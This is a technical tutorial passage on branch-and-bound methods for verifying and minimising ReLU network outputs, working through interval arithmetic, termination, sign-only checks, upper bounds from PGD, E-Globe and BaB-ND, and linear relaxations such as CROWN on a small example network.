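At level 1, the algorithm first bounds [0, 2] and finds an output of 1 at its midpoint, which becomes the new U. The box's lower bound of 0 is below 1, so the box goes on the list. The algorithm then evaluates the midpoint of [2, 4] and finds an output of 0. U falls to 0, and the algorithm deletes [0, 2] because nothing in it can be below 0. This removes half of the input range, including the local minimum at x = 1 where gradient descent got stuck. The lower bound of 0 was enough to eliminate the box,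 even though the true minimum on [0, 2] is 1.

By contrast, the algorithm never adds the level-3 box [2, 2.5] to the list, because the box's lower bound is 0 and U is already 0 when the algorithm computes that bound.

From level 3 onwards, the same three boxes around x = 3 survive at every level, only narrower each time. If w is their width, they are:

- [3 − w, 3], with lower bound −2w
- [3, 3 + w], with lower bound −4w
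- [3 + w, 3 + 2w], with lower bound −2w.

The middle bullet determines L. The true minimum on [3, 3 + w] is f(3) = 0, but interval arithmetic evaluates the two terms with negative weights, −1 and −3, at 3 + w instead of 3. The bound is therefore 4w too low, so halving the box's width halves the error.

The complete run looks like this:

| Level | Box width | Boxes bounded | Pruned | Kept | L | U | Gap | Boxes so far |
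| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 27 |
| 7 | 0.03125 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 33 |
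| 8 | 0.015625 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 39 |

At level 8 the gap is below 0.1, and the algorithm stops after bounding 39 boxes. It has proved that the global minimum lies between −0.0625 and 0. The proof consists of 20 boxes that cover [0, 4]. The 17 pruned boxes have lower bounds of at least 0, and the three remaining boxes have lower bounds of at least −0.0625. Those three cover about 1.2% of the input range.

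The algorithm bounded 39 boxes. Without pruning, it would have split every box at every level and bounded 511 to reach the same gap. Keeping the ties, as Boyd and colleagues do, would have raised the count to 61. The pseudocode checks the gap after each split, not after each level, so it would have stopped at 37.

The algorithm found the minimum at level 1, after three boxes. It used the other 36 to prove that there was nothing lower. It found the minimum early because x = 3 happened to be a midpoint, but even without such luck, proving a minimum often takes longer than finding it. Boyd reports that in one of the smaller examples, with 30 variables and 100 inequalities, the search found a solution with the minimum number of nonzero variables, 19, after 8 iterations but needed 124 to prove that no solution had fewer. With 50 variables, it took about 1,300 iterations to find a best solution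 and 3,665 to finish.

The incumbent can stay the same while the search progresses, as it did after level 1 in the example run. Progress then appears in L, the gap and the share of the input set that the algorithm has pruned, though these can improve unevenly. In a control theory problem with five variables, Boyd and colleagues saw no pruning for about the first 100 iterations. By about iteration 1,000, the search had pruned 82% of the volume and reduced the gap to 0.0155. It took roughly another 1,000 iterations to reach the tolerance of 0.001.

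### What termination requires

Valid lower bounds guarantee a correct answer if the algorithm stops, but it may never stop. Suppose a bounding method always returned the true minimum of a box minus 0.2. Its bounds would be valid, but the gap could never fall below 0.2, so a search with a tolerance of 0.1 would keep splitting forever.

The bounds must also become tight as boxes shrink. Boyd and colleagues require that for every tolerance ε there is a length δ such that the upper and lower bounds differ by at most ε on any box with no side longer than δ.

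Interval arithmetic satisfies this condition on any ReLU network. A linear layer widens ranges by at most a fixed factor set by its weights, and a ReLU never widens them. The width of the final range is therefore at most a constant times the longest side of the box. The output at the tested input lies within that range, so its distance from the lower bound shrinks along with the box.

We can work out the constant for the example network. Between the midpoint of a box of width w and either end, each hidden neuron's output changes by at most w/2. The absolute values of the output weights add up to 10, so the lower bound is at most 10 · w/2 = 5w below the output at the midpoint. With a tolerance of 0.1, boxes of width 0.02 or less are certain to be narrow enough. The width first falls below 0.02 at level 8, so we could have known before the run that the search would stop by then.

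For breadth-first search with halving along the longest side, this is enough to complete the proof. After enough levels, every box on the list is small. The box with the smallest lower bound, L, has a tested input whose output is within ε of L. U is no higher than that output, so the gap between U and L is within the tolerance.

A search that always splits the box with the smallest lower bound may leave some large boxes alone for a long time, so it needs a different argument. Boyd and colleagues give one:

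1. Suppose the search has gone on for so long that it has created k boxes, counting the pruned ones but not those it has since split. Their volumes add up to the volume of the input box, so at least one has no more than 1/k of it.
2. If the algorithm always splits along the longest side, no box becomes much longer than it is wide. The ratio of longest to shortest side never exceeds 2, or the ratio in the original box if that is larger. A box with a very small volume therefore has only short sides.
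3. The box that the algorithm split to create this one was at most twice as long on any side, so it was small too, and its upper and lower bounds differed by at most ε.
4. The algorithm chose that box because its lower bound was the smallest on the list, which means that it was equal to L. The gap was therefore at most ε at that moment, and the algorithm should already have stopped.

The argument would fail if the algorithm always split along the same coordinate. The boxes would get thinner along that coordinate but stay just as long along the others, so the bounds might never become tight.

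Entesari and colleagues use lower bounds that make it especially easy to see why the loop terminates. They first compute a limit K on how steeply the output can change. For each box, the network's output at the centre is the upper bound, and subtracting K times the distance from the centre to a corner gives the lower bound. The two bounds are therefore within ε of each other once that distance is at most ε/K.

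They also measured how much more work greater accuracy takes. In one test, a small network controls a system with two state variables, and predicting the system's behaviour over five time steps required solving 20 minimisation problems. The searches made about 1,100 splits in total with a tolerance of 0.1, about 4,300 with 0.01, and about 8,800 with 0.001. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller thus took about eight times as many splits, and the total time rose only from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. In the example run, greater accuracy adds even less work. Each new level halves the gap and adds six boxes, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes 57 boxes and 0.001 takes 75.

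But with a tolerance of 0, the example run would never end. The lower bound of the box [3, 3 + w] is −4w, which gets closer to 0 with every split but never reaches it. On a real computer, the splitting has to stop eventually because no representable numbers remain between the ends of the box. Van Emden and Moa design their variants to stop at the best answer the machine's precision allows.

If each split instead settles a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular neuron is active, a problem with n such questions has at most 2ⁿ combinations of answers. If the bounds are exact once every question has an answer, as they are in the problems that Boyd and colleagues consider, the algorithm terminates even with a tolerance of 0. This guarantee may be of little practical use, since 30 questions already have about a billion combinations of answers.

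### When only the sign matters

Verification usually requires only the sign of the minimum. Bunel and colleagues point out that the loop can determine this with one change, which is to start with U = 0 instead of an actual output. The algorithm then discards any box with a lower bound of at least 0, since it can't contain a counterexample. If it finds an input with a negative output, that input is a counterexample and the search stops. If the list empties first, the property holds everywhere.

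U is no longer an upper bound on the minimum here. If the minimum is 3, the search ends with U = 0 and does not find the 3. But it can discard boxes much earlier, and it no longer needs to compute a number for each box. It only needs to check whether a relaxation of the network, an easier problem that allows at least everything the network can do, permits a negative output in that box.

Below, we run this version on the example network with the same midpoints, interval bounds and breadth-first order as before. To check a property such as "the output is at least −1", we run it on f(x) + 1.

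| Property | Minimum after the reduction | Result | Boxes bounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| output at least −1 | 1 | proved | 11 |
| output at least −0.1 | 0.1 | proved | 35 |
| output at least −0.01 | 0.01 | proved | 53 |
| output at least 0 | 0 | search never ends | no limit |
| output at least 0.5 | −0.5 | counterexample at x = 3 | 3 |

Checking the first property takes 11 boxes, compared with 39 for the full minimisation. At level 3 only the box [3, 3.5] is left, with a lower bound of −2 + 1 = −1. Its two halves have lower bounds of 0 and 0.5, so the algorithm discards both, which leaves the list empty.

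The smaller the margin, the longer the proof takes, because the algorithm must keep splitting until the error in the lower bounds is smaller than the margin. Bunel and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They kept the network fixed and varied the margin of the property. With every solver they used, properties that held or failed by a large margin were easy to settle, and those with small margins were much harder.

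If the margin is exactly 0, the sign-only search never ends. The output is never negative, so there is no counterexample to find, but the lower bound next to x = 3 always stays slightly below 0. The full algorithm would stop here because it has a tolerance. Entesari and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping U as a true upper bound and stopping when L reaches 0, when U falls below 0, or when the gap between U and L is within the tolerance. In the last case, their search may report only that the minimum is very close to 0.

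It also matters whether the property allows an output of exactly 0. To prove that the example network's output is strictly above −1, the algorithm must keep boxes with a lower bound of exactly 0 and split them further, which raises the count from 11 to 17.

The verification program alpha-beta-CROWN uses a version of the sign-only loop when it splits input boxes. As Li and colleagues describe it, the program takes a batch of boxes off the list and computes their lower bounds in parallel on a graphics processor, which can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. It discards the boxes on which it has proved the output to be positive, splits the rest and puts the halves back on the list. If the list is empty, the program has verified the property. It looks for counterexamples separately, before the loop starts and within the smaller boxes while the loop runs.

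The program can also minimise an output. It then also computes an upper bound for each box, and prunes boxes by comparing their lower bounds with the best output so far. Li and colleagues stop this search after a fixed budget rather than at a chosen tolerance. The gap at that point is the most by which the best output can exceed the true minimum. If the sign-only search runs out of time with boxes still on its list, the program reports an inconclusive result.

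## How upper bounds are found

Line 8 of the loop evaluates the network at some input in each new box. The output at any such input is a valid upper bound on the minimum, so Bunel and colleagues conclude that heuristics, which often work but guarantee nothing, are good enough for this step.

### Choosing inputs to try

In their own experiments, Bunel and colleagues drew random inputs from each box. Each input requires only one evaluation of the network, and a graphics processor can evaluate thousands at once. Random sampling fails when low outputs occupy only a small share of the box. On the example network over [0, 4], outputs below 0.1 occur only within 0.05 of x = 3. That is 2.5% of the box, so a 90% chance of finding one requires 91 samples. In the half-box [2, 4], the share doubles and 45 samples are enough. The number of samples needed can grow sharply with the number of coordinates.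 If a low output requires each of ten coordinates to be in the right tenth of its range, only one sample in 10¹⁰ succeeds on average.

Testing the centre of the box also takes one evaluation, and its error shrinks along with the box. Corners are natural candidates because a linear function on a box always has its minimum at a corner, and a network is often close to linear in a small box. But a box with n coordinates has 2ⁿ corners, or about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels. One way to choose a corner is to use the slopes at the centre, taking the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive slope and the upper limit of the others. This corner attains the minimum if the network is linear throughout the box, but it may be a bad choice otherwise. In the example, both corners of [2, 4] give 2, the highest output in the box, while the centre gives 0. If the example run had tested corners instead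 of midpoints, it would have found x = 3 one level later and bounded 41 boxes instead of 39.

Many lower bounds come from a relaxation, an easier problem whose minimum can't exceed the network's. Evaluating the real network once at the input that minimises the relaxation gives an upper bound. For example, the line x/2 is never below ReLU(x−2) on [0, 4]. That neuron has output weight −3, so replacing it with the line can't raise the output. The relaxed function has its minimum, −1.5, at x = 3. The network's output there is 0, which is the global minimum.

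A looser relaxation can be lowest at an input that doesn't minimize the network. For example, on [2, 4] the network never falls below the line 6 − 2x, which is lowest at x = 4, where the network's output is 2. Interval arithmetic doesn't produce a single input, because it lets x take a different value in each term.

PGD, which moves an input downhill while keeping it in the box, takes more computation. Each step requires an evaluation and a gradient, so running 100 steps from each of ten starts requires 1,000 of each per box. PGD is more reliable on smaller boxes because they contain fewer local minima. On the original example network, it misses the global minimum from half of all starts. On [2, 4], it reaches that minimum from every start except x = 2 if the steps are small enough.

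The effect is larger on the network with the notch, whose minimum of −1.1 is at x = 3.95. Ten random starts in [0, 4] all miss the notch with probability 80%. If the ten starts are in [3.75, 4], the probability falls to about 1%. The loop can't prune this smaller box before finding the notch, because any valid lower bound for the box is at most −1.1. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the same reason for attacking the smaller boxes too.

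### What a better incumbent saves

A lower incumbent value lets the algorithm prune more boxes. Suppose we cut [0, 4] into 256 boxes of width 1/64 and compute the example network's interval lower bound on each. The number that survive pruning depends on the incumbent's value:

| Incumbent's value | Boxes that survive |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0 | 3 |

Gradient descent returns the value 1 when it gets stuck at the local minimum. If we keep 1 as the incumbent value and halve the width of the boxes, the number of surviving boxes rises from 68 to 132. If the incumbent value is the true minimum, the number stays at three when we halve the width.

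Even if the example run had started with the global minimizer, x = 3, as its incumbent, it would still have bounded 39 boxes. U can never fall below the global minimum f*, so if a box has a lower bound below f* − ε, the gap between U and that bound exceeds the tolerance ε whatever the incumbent. The algorithm must then either split the box or find a tighter bound for it. In the example run, the box [3, 3 + w] has a lower bound of −4w, so it needs splitting as long as w is above 0.025.

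When only the sign of the minimum matters, the loop already prunes at 0, so better upper bounds can't shorten the proof of a property that holds. They only help find a counterexample if the property fails.

### E-Globe's exact encoding of ReLU

E-Globe, the verification program by Li and colleagues, does more work for each upper bound than PGD. PGD changes only the input and recomputes the neurons' values from it. E-Globe gives the network to a nonlinear optimisation solver as constraints, and the solver adjusts the input and the neurons' values together.

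For a neuron with input z, the program introduces two variables, p and q, and requires that

z = p − q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0.

The neuron's output is p. If z = 3, the only solution is p = 3 and q = 0. If z = −2, it is p = 0 and q = 2. Without the condition pq = 0, called a complementarity constraint, p = 5 and q = 2 would also be allowed for z = 3, and the neuron could output 5 instead of 3.

The encoding follows from describing ReLU(z) as the nonnegative number closest to z. Here p is that number and q is how far it lies above z. If z is nonnegative, p equals z and q is 0. If z is negative, p is 0. Therefore, at least one of p and q is always 0.

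The constraints force p to equal ReLU(z), so any neuron values that satisfy them for a given input are the values the network would compute at that input. The solver's objective is then the network's real output, which is an upper bound on the global minimum even if the solver has found only a local minimum. By contrast, a point that satisfies the constraints of a relaxation may not correspond to any real evaluation of the network. Only unstable neurons, whose inputs can have either sign in the current box, need complementarity constraints, because the others are linear.

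The paper includes a small example with one input x in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and the output

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x + 0.5) + 0.1.

At x = −1 the neurons' inputs are −3 and 1.5. The first neuron therefore has p = 0 and q = 3, the second has p = 1.5 and q = 0, and the output is −2.9, the minimum. The first condition is z = p − q, as in the paper's main text. The appendix mistakenly has z = p + q, which would rule out negative neuron inputs and leave x = 0.5 as the only allowed input here.

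#### The softened constraint

Solvers have trouble with a product that must be exactly zero, so the program requires pq ≤ δ instead, with δ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. This can make a neuron's output slightly too high. The error is largest at z = 0, where p can reach √δ, or about 0.003 when δ = 10⁻⁵.

Li and colleagues report that softening changes their upper bounds by less than 10⁻⁵. An error that small can still matter when the minimum is close to zero. On the example network at x = 3, the third neuron has z = 1, so with δ = 10⁻⁵ its p can be about 1.00001. Its output weight is −3, so the solver could report a minimum of about −0.00003. The property "the output is at least 0" would then appear to fail, although it holds. Evaluating the real network once at the solver's input fixes this, since the output there is exactly 0.

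#### Warm starts

The solver, Ipopt, uses an interior-point method, which solves a sequence of large systems of linear equations. E-Globe splits boxes by fixing an unstable neuron as active or inactive. An active neuron has q = 0 and p = z, and an inactive one has p = 0 and z = −q. Each split therefore replaces one complementarity constraint with a few linear ones and leaves most of the problem unchanged. Ipopt can then start from the previous solution (a warm start) and usually needs only a few more steps. In one test case, over five rounds of splitting, warm starts made the solver two to five times faster.

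Running the solver takes much longer than computing a lower bound, so E-Globe runs it only once every several lower-bound computations. Its developers suggest spending about equal time on each. E-Globe also uses the solution to choose the next split, favouring splits that agree with which neurons are active at that solution. On one difficult image, this raised the lower bound faster than the standard rule did, mainly after about 200 rounds.

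#### Measured against PGD

Li and colleagues compared E-Globe's upper bounds with PGD's on the first 100 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and classified about 57% of images correctly. They measured how far each upper bound lay above the minimum found by a mixed-integer solver, which represents each unstable neuron with a variable that is 0 or 1.

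| Largest change allowed per input coordinate | PGD's average error | E-Globe's average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 0.204 | 0.003 |

These differences are large, but the two methods didn't run for the same amount of time. PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, while E-Globe took up to 30 seconds. Li and colleagues don't report the number of PGD steps or restarts, but 0.002 seconds is only enough for a short run. It is unclear how much of the difference would remain if PGD had the same time as E-Globe. Many of the mixed-integer runs also reached their limit of 2,500 seconds, so some of the reference values may not be exact minima.

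The lowest output PGD finds is an upper bound on the global minimum, whatever its sign. But the paper says that PGD gives no valid upper bound when it finds no counterexample, and reports its success rate as only 42% at the larger radius and 21% at the smaller one.

The bounds were looser on harder problems. On ten handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a network of two hidden layers of 50 neurons, E-Globe's average error was 0.0004 when each pixel could change by 0.01, and 0.43 when it could change by 0.1. With changes of 0.1, E-Globe took 1.4 seconds on average, and the mixed-integer solver took 161 seconds.

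Researchers only partly understand why a local solver gets so close to the global minimum. Li and colleagues prove that, under a standard regularity condition, the solution is the lowest point in its linear region if exactly one of p and q is positive for every unstable neuron. Another region could still contain a lower output. The requirement on p and q also fails at both minima inside the example network's box, because at x = 1 and x = 3 one neuron's input is exactly 0, so p = q = 0. On the CIFAR-10 images, at most ten neurons per solution, and usually fewer than five, had p = q = 0. The evidence that the solutions are close to the global minimum therefore comes from the experiments.

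#### From upper bounds to a verdict

E-Globe combines these upper bounds with lower bounds from bound propagation and stops when the gap between them is small enough. On an image that took the mixed-integer solver over 2,000 seconds, E-Globe found an upper bound close to the minimum in the first few rounds. After that, the gap shrank mainly because the lower bound rose, as in the example run.

Li and colleagues class their method, E-Globe, as formally incomplete, though they say it settles nearly all cases in practice. Liu and colleagues call a method complete only if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. E-Globe can stop with 0 still between its bounds. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, it may finish with a lower bound of −0.003 and an upper bound of 0.005, which locates the minimum to within the tolerance but doesn't determine its sign.

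The published pseudocode also contains an error, probably a misprint. It updates the global lower bound with the largest of the boxes' lower bounds, when only the smallest is valid. On the example network, the box [0, 1] has a lower bound of 1, so the printed rule could give a global lower bound of 1, although the true minimum is 0.

### When the value of the minimum matters

Someone choosing between two safe controllers may want to know how far each is from failing. The sign-only loop doesn't measure this, but the full loop gives a range. For the property that the example network's output is at least −1, the run with tolerance 0.1 shows that the safety margin is between 0.9375 and 1. The safe figure to use is 0.9375, because it comes from the lower bound. A longer search could raise it to at most 1.

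Alpha-beta-CROWN's minimisation mode uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find upper bounds. The user describes the calculation in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and sets limits on the inputs. The quantity to minimise must be a linear combination of the outputs, but the user can add any nonlinear formula to the calculation as an extra output.

Li and colleagues illustrate this mode with a controller that chooses an action u between −5 and 5. A model predicts the system's next state, which has two coordinates, and the program minimises the first plus half the second, subject to a safety constraint that the first stays below 2. An input in the box gives an upper bound only if it also satisfies this constraint. An action that leads to a first coordinate of 2.5 may have a very low objective value, but that value can't be used as an upper bound.

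The mode returns the lowest value found and the input that produces it. A better input may exist unless the gap between the upper and lower bounds has closed, although the tutorial calls the returned value optimal.

### Planning with a learned model

In *BAB-ND*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) use branch-and-bound to plan a robot's actions many steps ahead. They train a network to predict how objects move when a robot pushes them, then apply it repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in with the next action. The total cost depends only on the sequence of actions. If each action has two coordinates and the plan has 20 steps, planning means minimising the cost over a 40-dimensional box.

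Upper bounds matter most here because the robot needs a good plan more than a proof. BaB-ND searches each box with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans, keeps the best, and draws the next samples from a distribution fitted to them. After a split, the next search of the half containing the best plan can start from that plan. BaB-ND then chooses most of its next boxes by the lowest cost found in them and picks the rest at random, favoring those with low lower bounds.

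BaB-ND estimates its lower bounds because proved bounds become too loose to be useful for pruning when they are passed through many copies of the model. It stops the calculation at an intermediate layer instead of continuing back to the actions, and takes the range of each neuron there from the values observed during sampling. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these ranges may be too narrow, but argue that planning doesn't require "a strictly sound lower bound".

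Lower bounds estimated from samples can make the search discard the box that contains the minimum, as the notch shows. Suppose the incumbent is x = 3, with output 0, and the search samples only x = 3.8 and x = 3.9 in the box [3.75, 4]. The three notch neurons are inactive at both points. Interval arithmetic on the observed ranges gives an estimated lower bound of 1.2, so the algorithm discards the box, even though the minimum of −1.1 is inside it. Interval arithmetic on the full box gives a lower bound of −7, which would have kept the box. The predicted cost of BaB-ND's best plan is still a valid upper bound on the lowest predicted cost, but its lower bounds do not prove how close that plan is to the best one.

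#### What the experiments found

Shen and colleagues tested BaB-ND on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped object past obstacles, fitting two L-shaped objects together, routing a rope into a slot, and sorting objects. They compared it with gradient descent, CEM on its own and MPPI, another sampling method. These are the average costs on the four largest pushing problems, where lower is better:

| Model parameters | Steps planned | Gradient descent | MPPI | CEM | BaB-ND |
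| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 134,200 | 15 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| 134,200 | 20 | 64.5 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 46.2 |
| 530,200 | 15 | 54.7 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 41.6 |
| 530,200 | 20 | 60.3 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 34.7 |

BaB-ND found the plans with the lowest objective values in every case. Without obstacles, its advantage over CEM almost disappeared, with values of 25.7 for BaB-ND and 26.0 for CEM on the largest problem. On the rope task, the plans from BaB-ND, CEM and MPPI had similar objective values.

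To check the plans against known minima, Shen and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 36 simplified pushing problems without obstacles. Within 300 seconds, the solver found the optimal plan for six, a worse plan for three and no plan for the other 27. BaB-ND, CEM and MPPI all matched the six known minima to four decimal places, so these problems were too easy to show whether estimated bounds ever cause BaB-ND to discard the best plan.

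A harder test uses an artificial function with a known minimum, the sum of 5u² + cos(50u) over all coordinates. Each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, and there are about 16 local minima along each one. (The paper gives the minimum as about −1.98 per coordinate, but the printed formula's minimum is about −0.98, so the formula is probably missing a constant.) With 300 coordinates, BaB-ND's best value was 1.8 above the minimum, while the best value from CEM or MPPI was 92 above it.

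Pruning can explain little of that advantage. By the end, BaB-ND had discarded 85% of the volume with 50 coordinates but only about 1% with 300. It did well mainly by concentrating its samples on promising boxes, which made up 0.4% of the volume in the last round.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues measured how much the estimated bounds contribute on the robot tasks. Replacing them all with zero raised the average cost from 32.0 to 32.3 for pushing and from 31.0 to 33.6 for sorting. When they also switched off the rule for choosing promising boxes, the average cost rose to 34.6 for pushing and 34.5 for sorting.

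## How lower bounds are computed

A proof needs lower bounds that hold for every input in a box, although BaB-ND can work with estimated ones. Interval arithmetic provides bounds that always hold, but they are often so loose that the search has to split many boxes. The leading verification programs instead use linear inequalities, which take somewhat more computation per box but preserve much of the information about how the neurons depend on a shared input.

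### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a ReLU neuron has input z, output a and proven input limits l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active throughout the box and a = z. If u is at most 0, it is inactive and a = 0. Both cases are already linear. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation. The standard one allows every pair (z, a) that satisfies

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

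The first two inequalities hold because the output is the larger of 0 and z. The third holds because ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the straight line between its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together the inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and no smaller convex set contains the whole graph. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l).

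Bunel and colleagues credit this relaxation to Ruediger Ehlers, who used it in the verifier Planet. Another early verifier, Reluplex, replaced the third inequality with the horizontal bound a ≤ u, which is looser except at z = u.

On the box [0, 4], the first neuron of the example network is active, so a₁ = x. The other three are unstable:

| Neuron | Input | Output weight | l | u | Upper line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
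| 2 | x − 1 | +2 | −1 | 3 | 3x/4 |
| 3 | x − 2 | −3 | −2 | 2 | x/2 |
| 4 | x − 3 | +4 | −3 | 1 | x/4 |

### The linear program

Replacing the unstable ReLUs with triangles leaves only linear equations and inequalities, so minimising the output becomes a linear program. In a deep network, the program's variables are the inputs and outputs of all the neurons. Each layer contributes the equations that compute its neurons' inputs from the previous layer's outputs, and each unstable neuron contributes three inequalities. The values computed in any evaluation of the network satisfy all these constraints, so the program's minimum can't exceed the network's minimum output.

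For the example network, the program is to minimise

2 − a₁ + 2a₂ − 3a₃ + 4a₄

subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, a₁ = x and

max(0, x−1) ≤ a₂ ≤ 3x/4

max(0, x−2) ≤ a₃ ≤ x/2

max(0, x−3) ≤ a₄ ≤ x/4.

For a given x, the objective is lowest when a₂ and a₄ are as small as possible and a₃ is as large as possible. This leaves a function of x alone:

2 − x + 2 max(0, x−1) − 3x/2 + 4 max(0, x−3).

It falls from 2 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 1 and −1.5 at x = 3, then rises. The lower bound is therefore −1.5. Interval arithmetic gives −8, and the true minimum is 0. Reluplex's looser limit, a₃ ≤ 2, would give a bound of −5.

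### Passing inequalities backwards through the layers

Solving a linear program for every box takes a long time on a large network. CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this by choosing one line for each unstable neuron, so that a single pass through the layers gives a bound. It works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
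2. Replace the output a of each unstable neuron with a line in its input z. If the coefficient of a is positive, a lower a makes the sum lower, so use a line below the ReLU, a ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. If the coefficient is negative, use the triangle's upper line. Stable neurons need no approximation.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
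4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's input is left. The result is an inequality f(x) ≥ p·x + q that holds for every x in the box.
5. Minimise p·x + q over the box by setting each coordinate x_j to its lower limit if p_j is positive and to its upper limit if p_j is negative.

Collecting the terms in step 3 lets positive and negative contributions cancel before any limits enter the calculation. In the steering example, this reduces the output to x + 2y, which gives the exact range instead of the wider one from interval arithmetic.

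CROWN fixes the slopes in step 2 with a simple rule: α is 1 if u is at least −l, and 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower and upper lines. In the example network, neuron 2 has u = 3 and l = −1, so its slope is 1. Neuron 4 has u = 1 and l = −3, so its slope is 0. Neuron 3 has a negative weight and takes its upper line, x/2. The result is

f(x) ≥ 2 − x + 2(x−1) − 3x/2 + 0 = −x/2,

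which is lowest at x = 4. The lower bound is −2.

The method needs limits l and u for every hidden neuron before it can choose the lines. One way to get them is to treat each hidden neuron as the output and run the same procedure on the layers before it. Limits for the first layer follow directly from the input box, so the calculation can proceed one layer at a time. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues recommends this as the simplest and tightest approach, and notes that a backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

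### Optimised slopes

The line αz is a valid lower bound on the ReLU for every slope α from 0 to 1. If z is positive, the ReLU outputs z, and αz is at most z. If z is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, and αz is at most 0. A slope above 1 would fail for positive z, and a slope below 0 would fail for negative z.

We can therefore leave the slopes open and choose them later. In the example network, step 4 then gives

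f(x) ≥ 2 − 5x/2 + 2α₂(x−1) + 4α₄(x−3).

| α₂ | α₄ | Right-hand side | Lowest value on [0, 4] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 − 5x/2 | −8, at x = 4 |
| 1 | 0 | −x/2 | −2, at x = 4 |
| 1 | 1/8 | −1.5 | −1.5, everywhere |
| 1 | 1 | 7x/2 − 12 | −12, at x = 0 |

The last row gives a valid bound, but a worse one than interval arithmetic gives. The best choice, α₂ = 1 and α₄ = 1/8, gives −1.5, the same bound as the linear program.

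Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find good slopes by projected gradient descent, a method now known as α-CROWN. Suppose that it starts from CROWN's slopes, where the lowest point is x = 4. At that point, the bound rises by 4 for each unit of α₄, so the method increases α₄. Once α₄ passes 1/8, the lowest point moves to x = 0, where further increases lower the bound, so the method turns back. (The published formula takes the minimum over the slopes, but the best lower bound is the maximum.)

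Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a proven lower bound, apart from rounding errors, so gradient descent can safely choose them even though it can't certify a minimum when it searches over inputs. Stopping the descent early makes the bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give a lower bound equal to the linear program's minimum, a result that Xu and colleagues cite from earlier work. But the slopes also affect the limits of neurons in later layers. Optimising the slopes can tighten those limits and raise the lower bound above the linear program's minimum.

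For example, suppose f(x) feeds into one more ReLU neuron with output weight −1. The new output, −ReLU(f(x)), has a true minimum of −2 on [0, 4]. CROWN's fixed slopes place the new neuron's input z between −2 and 8, so its upper line is 0.8(z + 2). This line reaches 8 at z = 8, which gives a lower bound of −8 on the output. A linear program that uses the same line limits z to at most 5, where the line reaches 0.8 · 7 = 5.6, so the bound is −5.6. Optimised slopes narrow the range of z to between −1.5 and 5. The upper line for this range reaches only 5 at z = 5, which raises the bound to −5.

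Xu and colleagues saw the same thing on a real network. The linear program initially gave a much tighter bound than unoptimised slopes, but gradient descent soon produced a tighter one. A new linear program built from the improved limits gave a slightly tighter bound still. The linear program can't improve the limits l and u itself, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

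### The example search with tighter bounds

These are the lower bounds on the whole box and its two halves, and the number of boxes that the search needs at a tolerance of 0.1:

| Method | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | [2, 4] | Boxes bounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | −8 | 0 | −6 | 39 |
| CROWN with fixed slopes | −2 | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| Optimised slopes or linear program | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
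| True minimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

With optimised slopes, the search finishes after one split. It finds an output of 1 at the midpoint of [0, 2] and discards that half, because its lower bound is also 1. At the midpoint of [2, 4] it finds an output of 0, which equals that half's lower bound, so it discards that half too. The list is now empty, so the minimum is exactly 0.

With fixed slopes, the lower bound on [2, 4] stays at −2, and the interval has to be split again. Both halves then have a lower bound of 0, which ends the search.

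The example has only three unstable neurons on the full box, and one split leaves just one in each half. Splitting doesn't reduce the number this quickly in larger networks.

### Why splitting tightens the bounds

Splitting a box narrows the limits of the neurons, which shrinks the triangles. It can also make unstable neurons stable, so that their triangles disappear. On [2, 4], neurons 2 and 3 can no longer be inactive except at an end point, and the network simplifies to

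f(x) = 6 − 2x + 4 ReLU(x−3).

The remaining unstable neuron has a positive weight, so the function is convex on this box. With α₄ = 1/2, the lower bound is 6 − 2x + 2(x−3) = 0, a horizontal line that touches the graph at its minimum.

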